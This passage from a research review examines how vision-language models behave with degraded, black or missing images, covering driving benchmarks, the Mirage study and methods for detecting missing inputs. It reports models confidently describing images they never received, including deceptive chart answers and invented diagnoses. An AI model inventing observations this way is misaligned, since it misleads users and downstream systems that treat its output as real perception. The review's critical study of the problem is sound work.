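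Qwen2-VL-7B also seems to use images more when they show movement. A single frame often can't show whether a car is turning. When the model also received earlier frames, it scored 61.0% with normal images and 51.5% with black ones. Xie and colleagues rightly take the 51.5% as evidence that the model still guesses, but the gap between normal and black images grew from 2.5 to 9.5 points, which suggests that using a single frame partly explains the original result. With 200 questions, differences of this size are quite uncertain.

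A model can also get the same total with different images while giving different answers. With normal images, GPT-4o may have recognised more turns but misjudged more cars that were going straight. Comparing its answers question by question would show whether this happened.

The tests with people make it unlikely that the degraded pictures were easy to read. People's average score fell from 47.7 with normal pictures to 38.3 with degraded ones on perception, where a correct choice without an explanation earned 50 points, and from 69.5 to 54.1 on behaviour. The degradation therefore removed information that people were using. A model whose score did not change either reads degraded pictures better than people do or never relied on that information. The second explanation is much more plausible, because GPT-4o got only 59% of the perception questions right with clear pictures, compared with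 93% for people.

On another dataset, BDD-OIA, images did affect the scores of three of the four models tested. The fourth scored about the same without them. When the images were removed, Phi-3.5's F1 score for choosing the vehicle's actions fell from 29.1 to 15.4, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 27.0 to 17.6.

### A grader that receives only text

Written answers are even harder to judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded them from 0 to 100 by comparing them with the correct answer and, for some tasks, a description of the object. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 with normal images and 73.2 with black ones. An answer can score highly without containing any information about the scene, because advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any street. In the example of the car that showed no sign of turning, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 75 both with and without the real image.

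Invented answers didn't always score well. On prediction questions, black images cut Qwen2-VL-72B's score from 49.4 to 5.6 and the score of DriveLM's model from 44.3 to 4.7. There were only 61 such questions, but these drops are too large to be due to chance.

A degraded image can also mislead a model in a way that a black one can't. Xie and colleagues describe a scene with artificial motion blur in which GPT-4o answered that the vehicle was driving fast, apparently because it took the blur as a sign of speed. The answer got 100 points because the vehicle really was driving fast.

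### Telling the model what is wrong

To test whether the models could recognise degraded images, Xie and colleagues mentioned the fault in the question, for example by saying that it was a snowy day. The table shows how this changed accuracy on the perception questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Darkness | Snow | Water on the lens | Dead camera | Excess brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
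| GPT-4o | −13.0 | −8.3 | −5.8 | −12.9 | −8.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −20.6 | −32.0 | −37.0 | −6.1 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | −9.0 | −8.3 | −6.9 | +7.2 | −6.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +1.0 | +0.3 | +2.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 |

Accuracy fell partly because the models began to answer that they couldn't tell how the object was moving. The scoring counts this answer as wrong, though it may be the better one. Suppose a model gets 59 of 100 questions right and 41 wrong. If it then declines to answer 22 of them, chosen at random, it gives about 9 fewer wrong answers and 13 fewer right ones, so its accuracy falls by 13 points, as GPT-4o's did in the dark. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. In driving it often does, as long as the vehicle can respond to "I can't tell" by slowing down or relying on another sensor.

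If the model instead replaced 13 correct answers with wrong ones, its performance simply got worse. Xie and colleagues don't report how many answers were refusals, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 13-point drop came from refusals and how much from wrong answers. It would also matter which questions the model declined, because refusing at random is a crude form of caution, and a useful model would decline mainly the questions it was going to get wrong.

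Xie and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of the faults, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because a model might react to the word "dark" without examining the picture. GPT-4o lost about as much accuracy when the question mentioned excess brightness as when it mentioned snow. It lost 8.5 points when the question mentioned distorted colour saturation, which does little to hide a car. The experiment lacks a control that pairs a clear picture with a question wrongly describing it as dark. If accuracy fell there too, the wording would be responsible.

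In a second test, the models had to identify the fault themselves. GPT-4o was right in 40% of cases on average, and the best models, Oryx and Qwen2-VL-72B, in 52%. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 recognised 70% of the weather faults but still answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed, so a model can name a fault without taking it into account.

Xie and colleagues had a VLM, InternVL2, identify the fault and choose one of six image-restoration networks. A separate network then detected objects in the restored pictures. For one such detector, BEVFormer, the average score on degraded pictures rose from 30.6 to 35.4, compared with 51.7 on clear ones. Nearly all of the gain came from snow, where the score rose from 16.9 to 41.3. On pictures with reduced colour levels, restoration lowered the score from 36.4 to 29.7, so the method needs an option to leave pictures unrestored. The artificial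 snow may also be easier to remove than real snow, since the same software degraded both the test pictures and those used to train the restoration network.

### What the RoboSense entries changed

The RoboSense Challenge, a competition held with the robotics conference IROS in 2025, included a driving track based on DriveBench. The track's hidden final test used possibly degraded images. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The first phase counts for 20% of the final score and the second for 80%. The last three columns below come from the second phase.

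| Entry | Model | Final score | Perception, multiple choice | Prediction | Naming the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQL | InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 53.1% | 69.9% | 100% |
| UCAS-CSU | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.6 | 84.7% | 51.5% | 99.0% |
| AutoRobots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.1 | 63.3% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| CVML | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.2 | 58.2% | 49.6% | 90.4% |
| UQMM | Senna-VLM | 53.9 | 70.4% | 65.5% | 51.9% |
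| Baseline | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.5 | 78.6% | 61.6% | 81.7% |

TQL, the winning team, first trained its model on answers and reasoning that a larger model had generated. It joined the six camera views into one picture in a fixed order, gave rarer question types more weight in training, and combined several models' answers by vote. UCAS-CSU didn't retrain its model. It sorted the questions by type, wrote a separate prompt for each, and added enlarged pictures of the object in question and earlier frames where they seemed useful. AutoRobots also sorted the questions, and trained its model with LoRA on examples that included reasoning. UQMM trained most directly for degraded input, using LoRA on a mixture of clear pictures and pictures with the 15 DriveBench faults.

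The winner, TQL, got most of its lead from written answers. It scored 57.7 on written-answer questions about particular objects, compared with 21.7 for the baseline. On multiple-choice perception questions, it scored 25 points below the baseline, while a team outside the top five got 99%. These results don't fit well with the idea that TQL's model reads degraded images best.

The prediction questions still seem to have imbalanced answers. In the first phase, the baseline and two teams with different methods all scored exactly 59.2%. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025), the CVML team's report, also gives 59.2% for the small Qwen model under every prompt tried. Most likely, all of these systems gave the same answer to every question. If so, a constant answer would probably score about 61.6% in the second phase, where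 the baseline and another team again scored almost the same. Only two of the five winners did better than that.

CVML's method is the easiest to mistake for robustness. The team put nuScenes's human-made labels into the prompt, including each object's type, distance and whether it was moving. A model can then answer many perception questions from the text, however bad the image is. A vehicle on the road has no such labels, though its LiDAR and radar could supply a rougher version. The 96% accuracy the team claims under severe degradation seems to be for the questions in which the model had to name the fault.

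In Yu and colleagues' own tests on the second phase, the unmodified 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 52.8 and the 7-billion version scored 40.6. The official second-phase score for their entry is 52.9, although their report gives 67.4 for their best version. Much of some winners' lead over the baseline may therefore come from using a larger model. Yu and colleagues also found two problems with the scoring. Longer written answers got higher grades, and the software marked a bare "A" as wrong but accepted "A" followed by the text of the option.

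Kong and colleagues don't report how the winning systems performed with black images, so readers can't tell from the scores how much those systems relied on the cameras.

### Newer models in glare, fog and blur

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, October 2026) tested five newer models with up to about ten billion parameters. Three are general-purpose, and two, DriveFusionQA and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, are made for driving. The team added artificial glare, fog, motion blur or blurred lens patches to the images in four datasets.

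No fault lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on 1,000 questions based on French driving theory tests. The models scored between 44% and 56%, with two to four options per question. The small drops could mean that the models coped well with the faults, or that they answered mostly from knowledge of traffic rules. The team didn't test black images, so the doubt about DriveBench applies here too.

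The 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA-mini, the dataset used for mPnP-LLM, depend more on details such as the number and position of objects. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct, so the scores aren't comparable with mPnP-LLM's exact-match scores.

| Model | Normal | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Patches on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
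| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

Four of the models clearly got worse in glare, so they must use the pictures for at least some of these questions. DriveFusionQA scored slightly higher with every fault than with none. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a model that makes little use of the pictures would also produce this pattern.

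The models' confidence didn't fall with their accuracy. In glare, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell by almost 13 points, and its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. Errors this large suggest that the model is overconfident throughout, in which case its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 92% with normal images and 93% in glare. A safety system that relied on a drop in the model's confidence would not have detected the glare.

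Mammen and colleagues also tested whether a different measure of uncertainty, based partly on how much the answer depends on relevant parts of the picture, could separate right answers from wrong ones. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is rated less uncertain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. For LLaVA-OneVision, AUROC fell from 64.7% with normal pictures to 52.1% in glare, barely better than guessing. It fell less for Qwen3.5, from 67.0% to 60.0%, and rose slightly for Alpamayo.

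The study simulated glare as a bright spot placed at random in the image. Real glare could do more harm than these results suggest, because low sun usually shines from just above the road ahead, where it hides the traffic that matters most. However, the study tested small models chosen for speed, so its results don't show how the largest models of late 2026 would perform.

### Emphasising the relevant parts of the picture

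Another method, Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), needs no further training. It uses the attention weights in selected layers to find the parts of a picture that matter for the question, and gives those parts more weight in the answer. On the three larger datasets, VEA raised accuracy in 40 of the 60 combinations of model, dataset and fault, though many of the changes were too small to be meaningful.

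On NuScenes-QA-mini, VEA recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen3.5 lost to glare. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the same dataset by 3 to 9 points with degraded images, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 1 to 4. Alpamayo did worse with VEA on STRIDE-QA, which asks for distances and directions. Those answers often depend on movement between frames, and VEA adds no information about movement.

Most of VEA's benefit doesn't seem specific to degraded pictures. On the driving theory questions, Alpamayo's accuracy rose with VEA by 7.4 points on normal pictures and by 6.7 to 7.8 points on degraded ones. Some of this gain may come from the longer answers the team allowed with VEA, up to 512 tokens compared with 128 without it. VEA also made Alpamayo's confidence less reliable on these questions.

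VEA usually added less than a second per question, but it took about three seconds for DriveFusionQA on STRIDE-QA. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 14 metres in one second and 42 metres in three. The delay would matter more for a system that decides when to brake than for one that only explains its driving.

Answering questions is also only a side task for Alpamayo, whose main output is the vehicle's path. A degraded image could change that path without changing the model's answers, or the reverse. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests driving more directly by measuring how sensor and prompt faults affect the predicted path. Its model also receives LiDAR and radar data.

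## General-purpose models asked about images that were never sent

DriveBench's black pictures still passed through the image encoder, so the models received some visual features. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) instead asked commercial models about X-rays, paintings and number plates without sending any pictures, and the models usually answered as if they had received one.

### Mirages, hallucinations and guesses

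Asadi and colleagues define a mirage as an answer that describes a picture the model never received, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the picture is missing. Suppose a program sends a model the question "What colour is the traffic light ahead?" If the model has the picture and its answer adds a cyclist who isn't in it, the cyclist is an ordinary hallucination, a false detail about a real input. If no picture arrived and the model answers that the light is red and a van is waiting at it, the answer is a mirage. If the model answers that it has no picture but the light may well be red, the answer is an open guess, and the program's developers can decide what to do with it.

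Not everyone makes this distinction. In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses the term "input hallucinations", which includes content invented in place of a missing input.

A mirage can also be correct, since the light may really be red. *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the term to cases where the model received the picture but relied on the text of the question. A single answer can't reveal this, so the test compares the model's answers to the same question with and without the picture.

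### Two hundred questions with nothing attached

The team's Phantom-0 test has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and floor plans. The team gave each question to 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude without further instructions, but added "Answer based on the image" to a few questions that would otherwise have made sense without a picture.

The models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, on average across the categories. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with convincing anatomical detail.

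The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction typical of those developers use, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. In the companies' chat interfaces, responses noted the missing image more often, presumably because of extra safeguards there, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question largely removed this advantage.

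The counting method probably inflates the rates a little. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing picture or expressed doubt, and every other answer counted as a mirage, even if it was empty. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and the team doesn't report comparing its judgements with human ones. Still, these problems could hardly account for rates above 90%.

In a separate test, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often. Asadi and colleagues call this a bias towards disease. The prompt may have contributed by asking for a "final diagnosis", as may the fact that people tend to photograph a mole because it worries them. A driving model may well have the opposite bias, because most recorded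 driving, including DriveLM's, is uneventful. Inventing a clear road is more dangerous than inventing an obstacle, at least if the vehicle would otherwise have slowed down.

### Following orders instead of admitting the gap

Some mirages may come from instructions that leave the model no way to say an image is missing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often the model still attempted an answer. GPT-5.2 attempted one in 88.8% of cases when the prompt had strict output rules, such as answering only with a whole number, and in 54% when the rules were lenient. OpenAI's explanation is that the model prioritized following the instructions over declining to answer. That accounts for about 35 points of GPT-5.2's rate, but not for the remaining 54% or for GPT-5.1's rate, which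 was 34% under either kind of rule.

Asadi and colleagues suspect that the way models are trained is a deeper cause. Training rewards a model for producing the right words, so if the question alone makes those words likely, training does little to make the model use the picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds that ordinary training never teaches a model what to do when the visual evidence is missing or irrelevant. Modality dropout addresses a similar problem, but a robot that loses a camera has to carry on with its other inputs, whereas here the model should decline to answer.

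Training can change this behaviour. According to OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5, the company removed images and other important content from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On the charts test, GPT-5 with reasoning gave deceptive answers in 9% of cases, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. The higher rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggest that the improvement did not last, though OpenAI may have changed the test between reports.

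### Accuracy without the pictures

To measure how much of a model's benchmark performance needs pictures at all, Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of them correctly with the images and 47.9% (829 questions) without them. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, was 63%. Across four models and six benchmarks, three medical and three general, the average mirage score was 70 to 80%.

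The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* concludes that the images contributed only the remaining 20 to 30% of performance. This overstates the case, because the mirage score gives credit for lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so a model that guessed at random would get 25% right. Against GPT-5.1's 76.0%, that would already be a mirage score of 33%. Subtracting the 25% from both accuracies gives a fairer figure:

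(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45%

The table applies the same correction to every case where the team published the number of correct answers without images. The other two benchmarks have five options per question, so guessing gives 20% accuracy.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
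| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
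| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The nine mirage scores average 63%, or 47% after correction, which is still high for questions meant to test vision. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, a set of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans, because guessing alone gets half of them right. VQA-RAD is very likely the benchmark with the highest average in the study, 99%, because models scored far lower on the other two medical benchmarks.

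The table also contradicts one of the team's main claims, that on every benchmark, every model scored more points without images than it gained when they were added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points. The published counts may come from a different run, but the claim needs softening.

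High accuracy without images doesn't prove that a model produced mirages, either. The prompts for these three benchmarks told the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that had noticed the missing image would still have had to choose. The prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate test without images, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate when the prompt included the benchmark's name, which suggests that during training it had learned patterns from the published questions, or even some of the answers.

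### Leaving out the picture and telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 in what they call guess mode. The questions were the same and the images were still missing, but the prompt told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the notice made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

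The team infers that the model has two modes. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it doesn't, it makes up a plausible image, which gives it access to associations it would not otherwise use. This may be partly right, since describing a typical image of a disease could bring up facts that help to choose between the options.

But simpler explanations are possible. The phrase "Take your best guess" could lead a model to put less effort into the question. This would probably be enough to lower accuracy, because the team found that extended reasoning raised accuracy both with and without images. The notice may also have made the model more cautious, so it chose a vaguer option or declined to choose. Or the unusual extra sentences may have made a memorised answer harder to reproduce.

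The experiment can't separate these explanations because the prompt changed in several ways at once. One useful control would be to attach the images and still ask for a best guess. Another would be to tell the model that the images are missing but ask it to reason as carefully as usual. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference, and they tested only one model this way.

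People who write benchmarks often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model to guess. Whatever the cause of this result, it means that method will miss some of those questions.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the X-rays from 100,000 of its public training questions and used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on the remaining text. They chose a model released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it was unlikely to have already seen the questions.

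On the hidden test set, this model outperformed all the large multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. It had no image encoder, so it must have relied entirely on the questions and answer options. If wrong options tended to be shorter or less specific than right ones, for example, the model could easily have learned that from 100,000 examples.

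Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, calls the study "damning" and singles out this result. The result is damning for the benchmark but weaker evidence about the large models, because the small model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not. DriveLM's model had the same advantage, since it was trained on questions like those in its test. Radiologists might also score higher after similar practice without getting better at reading X-rays.

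### Removing three quarters of the questions

The team's remedy, B-Clean, filters an existing benchmark for a particular group of models. Each model first answers all the questions without images. B-Clean then removes every question that any model got right, and the models answer the rest with images. The table shows accuracy with images before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
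|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed 74 to 77% of each benchmark, but much of that was probably due to lucky guesses rather than flawed questions. If every question in a four-option test needed its image, three models without images could only guess at random. The chance that all three are wrong is (3/4)³, or 42%, so the filter would remove 58% of a perfect test. With five options, it would remove 49%. The actual figures are clearly higher, so models can do better than chance on many of the questions without the images. Using more models increases the number of questions removed by luck, and ten models guessing at random would remove 94% of a perfect four-option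 test.

Removing questions that models guessed correctly by luck makes a benchmark smaller but not harder on average. The scores must therefore fall mostly because the filter also removes questions that the text helps to answer, which are probably easier in general. On MicroVQA, the remaining questions are so hard that the models score close to chance even with the images. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, since such questions are more likely to remain after filtering.

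Asadi and colleagues point out that filtering changed the rankings on two of the three benchmarks. But Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, before and after filtering, and only second and third place switched. After filtering, those two places were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 on MedXpertQA-MM, or about five and ten questions, which could easily be due to chance. The team warns that the filtered scores are suitable only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

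### Results from 2026

The companies have replaced all of these models, and the evidence on their successors is patchy. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, up from 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. The prompts were not specifically about images, so the figure can't be compared with Phantom-0's, but it suggests that the problem is shrinking in some of the strongest models.

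OpenAI describes its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra as filling in routine gaps from context and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. This would work well if the model asked for a missing image, but if it treated the image as a routine gap, it would produce a mirage, answering as if it had seen an image that was never sent.

Other vision-language models still do badly. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57 to 75% in 14 models, using 19,004 samples that included blank and unrelated images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports rates of 45 to 88% in ten models before retraining. A wrong image is harder to notice than a missing one, so these rates are not directly comparable with Phantom-0's either. They still matter for sensors, because a faulty camera may well send an old or useless picture instead of none.

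### A dropped frame

A person who forgets to attach a photograph will usually notice when the answer describes something else, but a program may not detect the error. If an upload fails or software drops a frame before passing the request on, the model can return a normal-looking description, which the next program will treat as an observation.

Automated systems are more exposed to this problem than people using a chat interface, because they usually send the same text with every frame, which tends to mention the image and demand an answer in a fixed format. Mentioning an attachment raised the mirage rate in Asadi and colleagues' tests, and requiring a strict format raised it for GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's tests. A developer can reduce the risk by letting the model answer "no image received" and by having the software count the images before sending them. A vision-language-action model outputs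 movements, so it may also have no way to report that an image is missing.

How often this would happen in a vehicle is unknown. Asadi and colleagues did not test any driving systems or use LiDAR, thermal or event data. They also did not test a partial loss, such as one missing view out of six. In that case, the other five views might help the model notice the gap, or they might help it invent a more convincing picture.

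The results also don't mean that these models ignore the images they do receive. GPT-5.1 scored 28 percentage points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them. With images, it also correctly answered 67% of the 428 questions that it and both Gemini models had got wrong without them, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

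## Detecting a missing input and choosing another sensor

Counting the images before sending them detects a missing file, but not a black, frozen or misdirected image. A model's stated confidence is also a poor warning, since it hardly changed in glare in the driving tests. The table compares four other ways to detect a missing or useless input.

| Method | What it reads | When it acts | Bad inputs caught | Good inputs rejected | Extra work |
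|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the input | Picture and question | Before the model answers | About 90% | About a third | 0.17 seconds per question |
| Reading internal activity | Numbers inside the model | After the answer, before its release | Not measured | Not measured | A trained probe for each model |
| Comparing answers | Answers with and without the picture | After both answers | Not measured | Perhaps 31–63% of correct answers | A second answer |
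| Training to decline | Picture and question | While the model answers | About 91% | About 15% | Retraining, but nothing in use |

The figures come mostly from questions about medical images and documents, and none come from driving. The first and last rows use similar mixtures of black and wrong pictures but score them differently.

### Checking the picture against the question

Miah and colleagues test each question with the right picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, a wrong picture of a different kind, and a black picture. Three quarters of the 19,004 samples are invalid, so the highest possible mirage rate is 75%. They report rates of 57 to 75% for ordinary models, which means that even the most cautious of the 14 models answered about three quarters of the questions it should have refused.

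Their check first uses simple pixel statistics to reject a picture if its pixel brightness varies too little, or if all parts of the picture have nearly the same amount of variation. These rules caught all 4,751 black pictures and wrongly rejected 120 of the 14,253 real ones, mostly low-contrast ones. The second rule would probably catch random noise as well, but the "blank/noise" category contained only black pictures. The team proposes replacing a missing picture file with a black picture so that the same rules reject it, although software that can detect the missing file could just as well refuse directly.

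A wrong picture is harder to detect. The team uses a separate, frozen copy of CLIP, which converts pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. At each of CLIP's 32 layers, the software measures how similar each patch of the picture is to the question and averages the ten best matches. In the early layers, this average is about 0.12 whether or not the picture fits the question. In the late layers, it rises to about 0.20 for fitting pictures and stays near 0.13 for the others. The final score is

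score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late average + 0.15 × (late − early average) + 0.10 × slope

where the slope measures how steadily the similarity rises from layer to layer. If the score is too low, the vision-language model never receives the question.

This method correctly classified the picture as fitting, wrong or black in 83.5% of the samples. It accepted an invalid picture, meaning a wrong or black one, in 7.5% of all samples, or 10% of those with invalid pictures. It rejected all the black pictures, so it must have accepted about 15% of the wrong ones. These figures also imply that it rejected roughly a third of the fitting pictures.

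Adding the model's own judgement of the picture helps, but the check can then run only after the model has answered. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the combined system rejected 19% of valid pictures and accepted 13% of invalid ones. Asking the same model to classify the picture before answering gave almost the same overall accuracy, 88.7% against 88.4%, but accepted more invalid pictures. Asking was much less reliable with small models, and BLIP-2 accepted every picture.

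The 32-layer measurement may not be worth the trouble. A single similarity score from a newer encoder, SigLIP, separated valid from invalid pictures better than the layered score (AUROC 0.908 against 0.880). In the combined system, the two scores performed about equally well.

Rejecting 19% of good pictures would make the system almost useless in a vehicle, where faults are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is black. Out of 100,000 frames, the system would catch all 100 black ones but also reject about 19,300 good ones, so only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. Using the pixel statistics alone, the system rejected 0.9% of good pictures in the test, which would still produce about nine false alarms for every genuine one. Waiting for several bad frames in a row would remove some false alarms, but not those from a dark tunnel, where every frame has little contrast.

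Wrong pictures from the same camera are even harder to detect. On one set of chest X-ray questions, the layered score did no better than chance at distinguishing the right X-ray from another patient's (AUROC 0.497). Street scenes can pose the same problem. An old frame of a road still fits the question "Is there a car ahead?", so a check on whether the picture suits the question is unlikely to reject it.

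### Reading the model's internal activity

A model can also receive the right picture and ignore it. *Mirage Probes* looks for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The team records the numbers that pass between the layers while the model processes its question, picture and answer, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on them:

probability of a mirage = σ(w · h + b)

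Here h is the list of recorded numbers, w and b are trained, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not give to users of closed models. It also can't run until the model has finished its answer, because the team averages h over the words of the answer or includes its last token.

To get labelled examples for training a probe, the team asks each question again without the picture. If the two answers agree and use similar words, they label the original answer a mirage. If the model says it can't answer without the picture, they label the original answer as based on the picture. They leave out unclear cases.

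These labels are only a proxy for whether a model uses the picture. A model may read a red traffic light correctly from the photograph and also guess "red" without it, so its correct reading would be labeled a mirage. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that reports a missing picture may still ignore one it is given and answer from the wording of the question.

The probes predicted these labels with 57 to 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. To make sure the probes weren't just recognising certain topics, the team used pairs of slightly reworded questions about the same picture, one with each label. A classifier that read only the words of the answers scored 45 to 67% on these pairs. For Qwen on MMMU-Pro, the probe scored only three points higher than this classifier, 58% against 55%.

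A second kind of probe uses the difference between the model's internal activations with and without the picture, and its accuracy was 71 to 97%. The high figures may be partly circular, because the labels depend on whether the model declined to answer without the picture, and the activations from that run presumably show whether it declined. This probe also requires running the model twice, so software could read both answers instead.

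*Mirage Probes* suggests that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms something like an imaginary picture and answers from it. In the other, it works out the answer from the text alone. The main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, the medical dataset, where the answers are hardest to guess from the questions. The team presents this as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the model's internal activity.

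The method has done only moderately well as a practical detector. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* ran the published code on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that 13.1% of invalid inputs still led to mirages, compared with 6.4% for a version of the model trained to decline. Accuracy on valid pictures was also lower, at 39% against 51%. Miah and colleagues had more success with a different probe, trained to recognise wrong pictures rather than unused ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.903, but only 0.813 when they read another layer, so someone has to find the right layer for every new model.

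### Asking twice, with and without the picture

The comparison used to produce those labels can also serve as a detector on its own. A program asks the model the same question with and without the picture and raises an alarm if the answer stays the same. This works with closed models because the program needs only their answers.

Suppose a model interprets images from working cameras perfectly but, when it has no image, always answers "Yes" to "Is there a car ahead?" because there usually is one.

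| Situation | Answer with the picture | Answer without it | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, camera working | Yes | Yes | False alarm |
| Clear road, camera working | No | Yes | No alarm |
| Camera black, model guesses | Yes | Yes | Correct alarm |
| Car ahead, camera frozen on a clear road | No | Yes | Missed fault |

If 80 of 100 frames contain a car, the check rejects 80 correct answers from a working camera. It also misses the most dangerous fault in the table, because the frozen picture did change the answer.

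No one has published a false-alarm rate for this check, but GPT-5.1's scores on MMMU-Pro allow a rough estimate. Asadi and colleagues found that the model scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it must have answered between 23.9% and 47.9% of the questions correctly both times. Because the check rejects answers that stay the same without the image, it would have rejected between 31% and 63% of the model's correct answers with images. Some of these rejections may not be false alarms, since the model may have ignored some of the images.

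Comparing probabilities instead of answers would help. Say the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 with the picture and 0.80 without it. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.80) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.20) = 0.18

The result is 0 for a model that ignores its picture. An alarm threshold of 0.1 would accept the correct "Yes", even though the answer did not change. But many closed models don't provide these probabilities, and a black picture can also shift them despite containing no information.

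Asking the same question several times with the picture in place is no substitute, because a model can give the same made-up answer every time. Miah and colleagues sampled 11 answers per question and measured how much their meanings varied, which gave an AUROC of only 0.606.

### Why ordinary training leaves room for mirages

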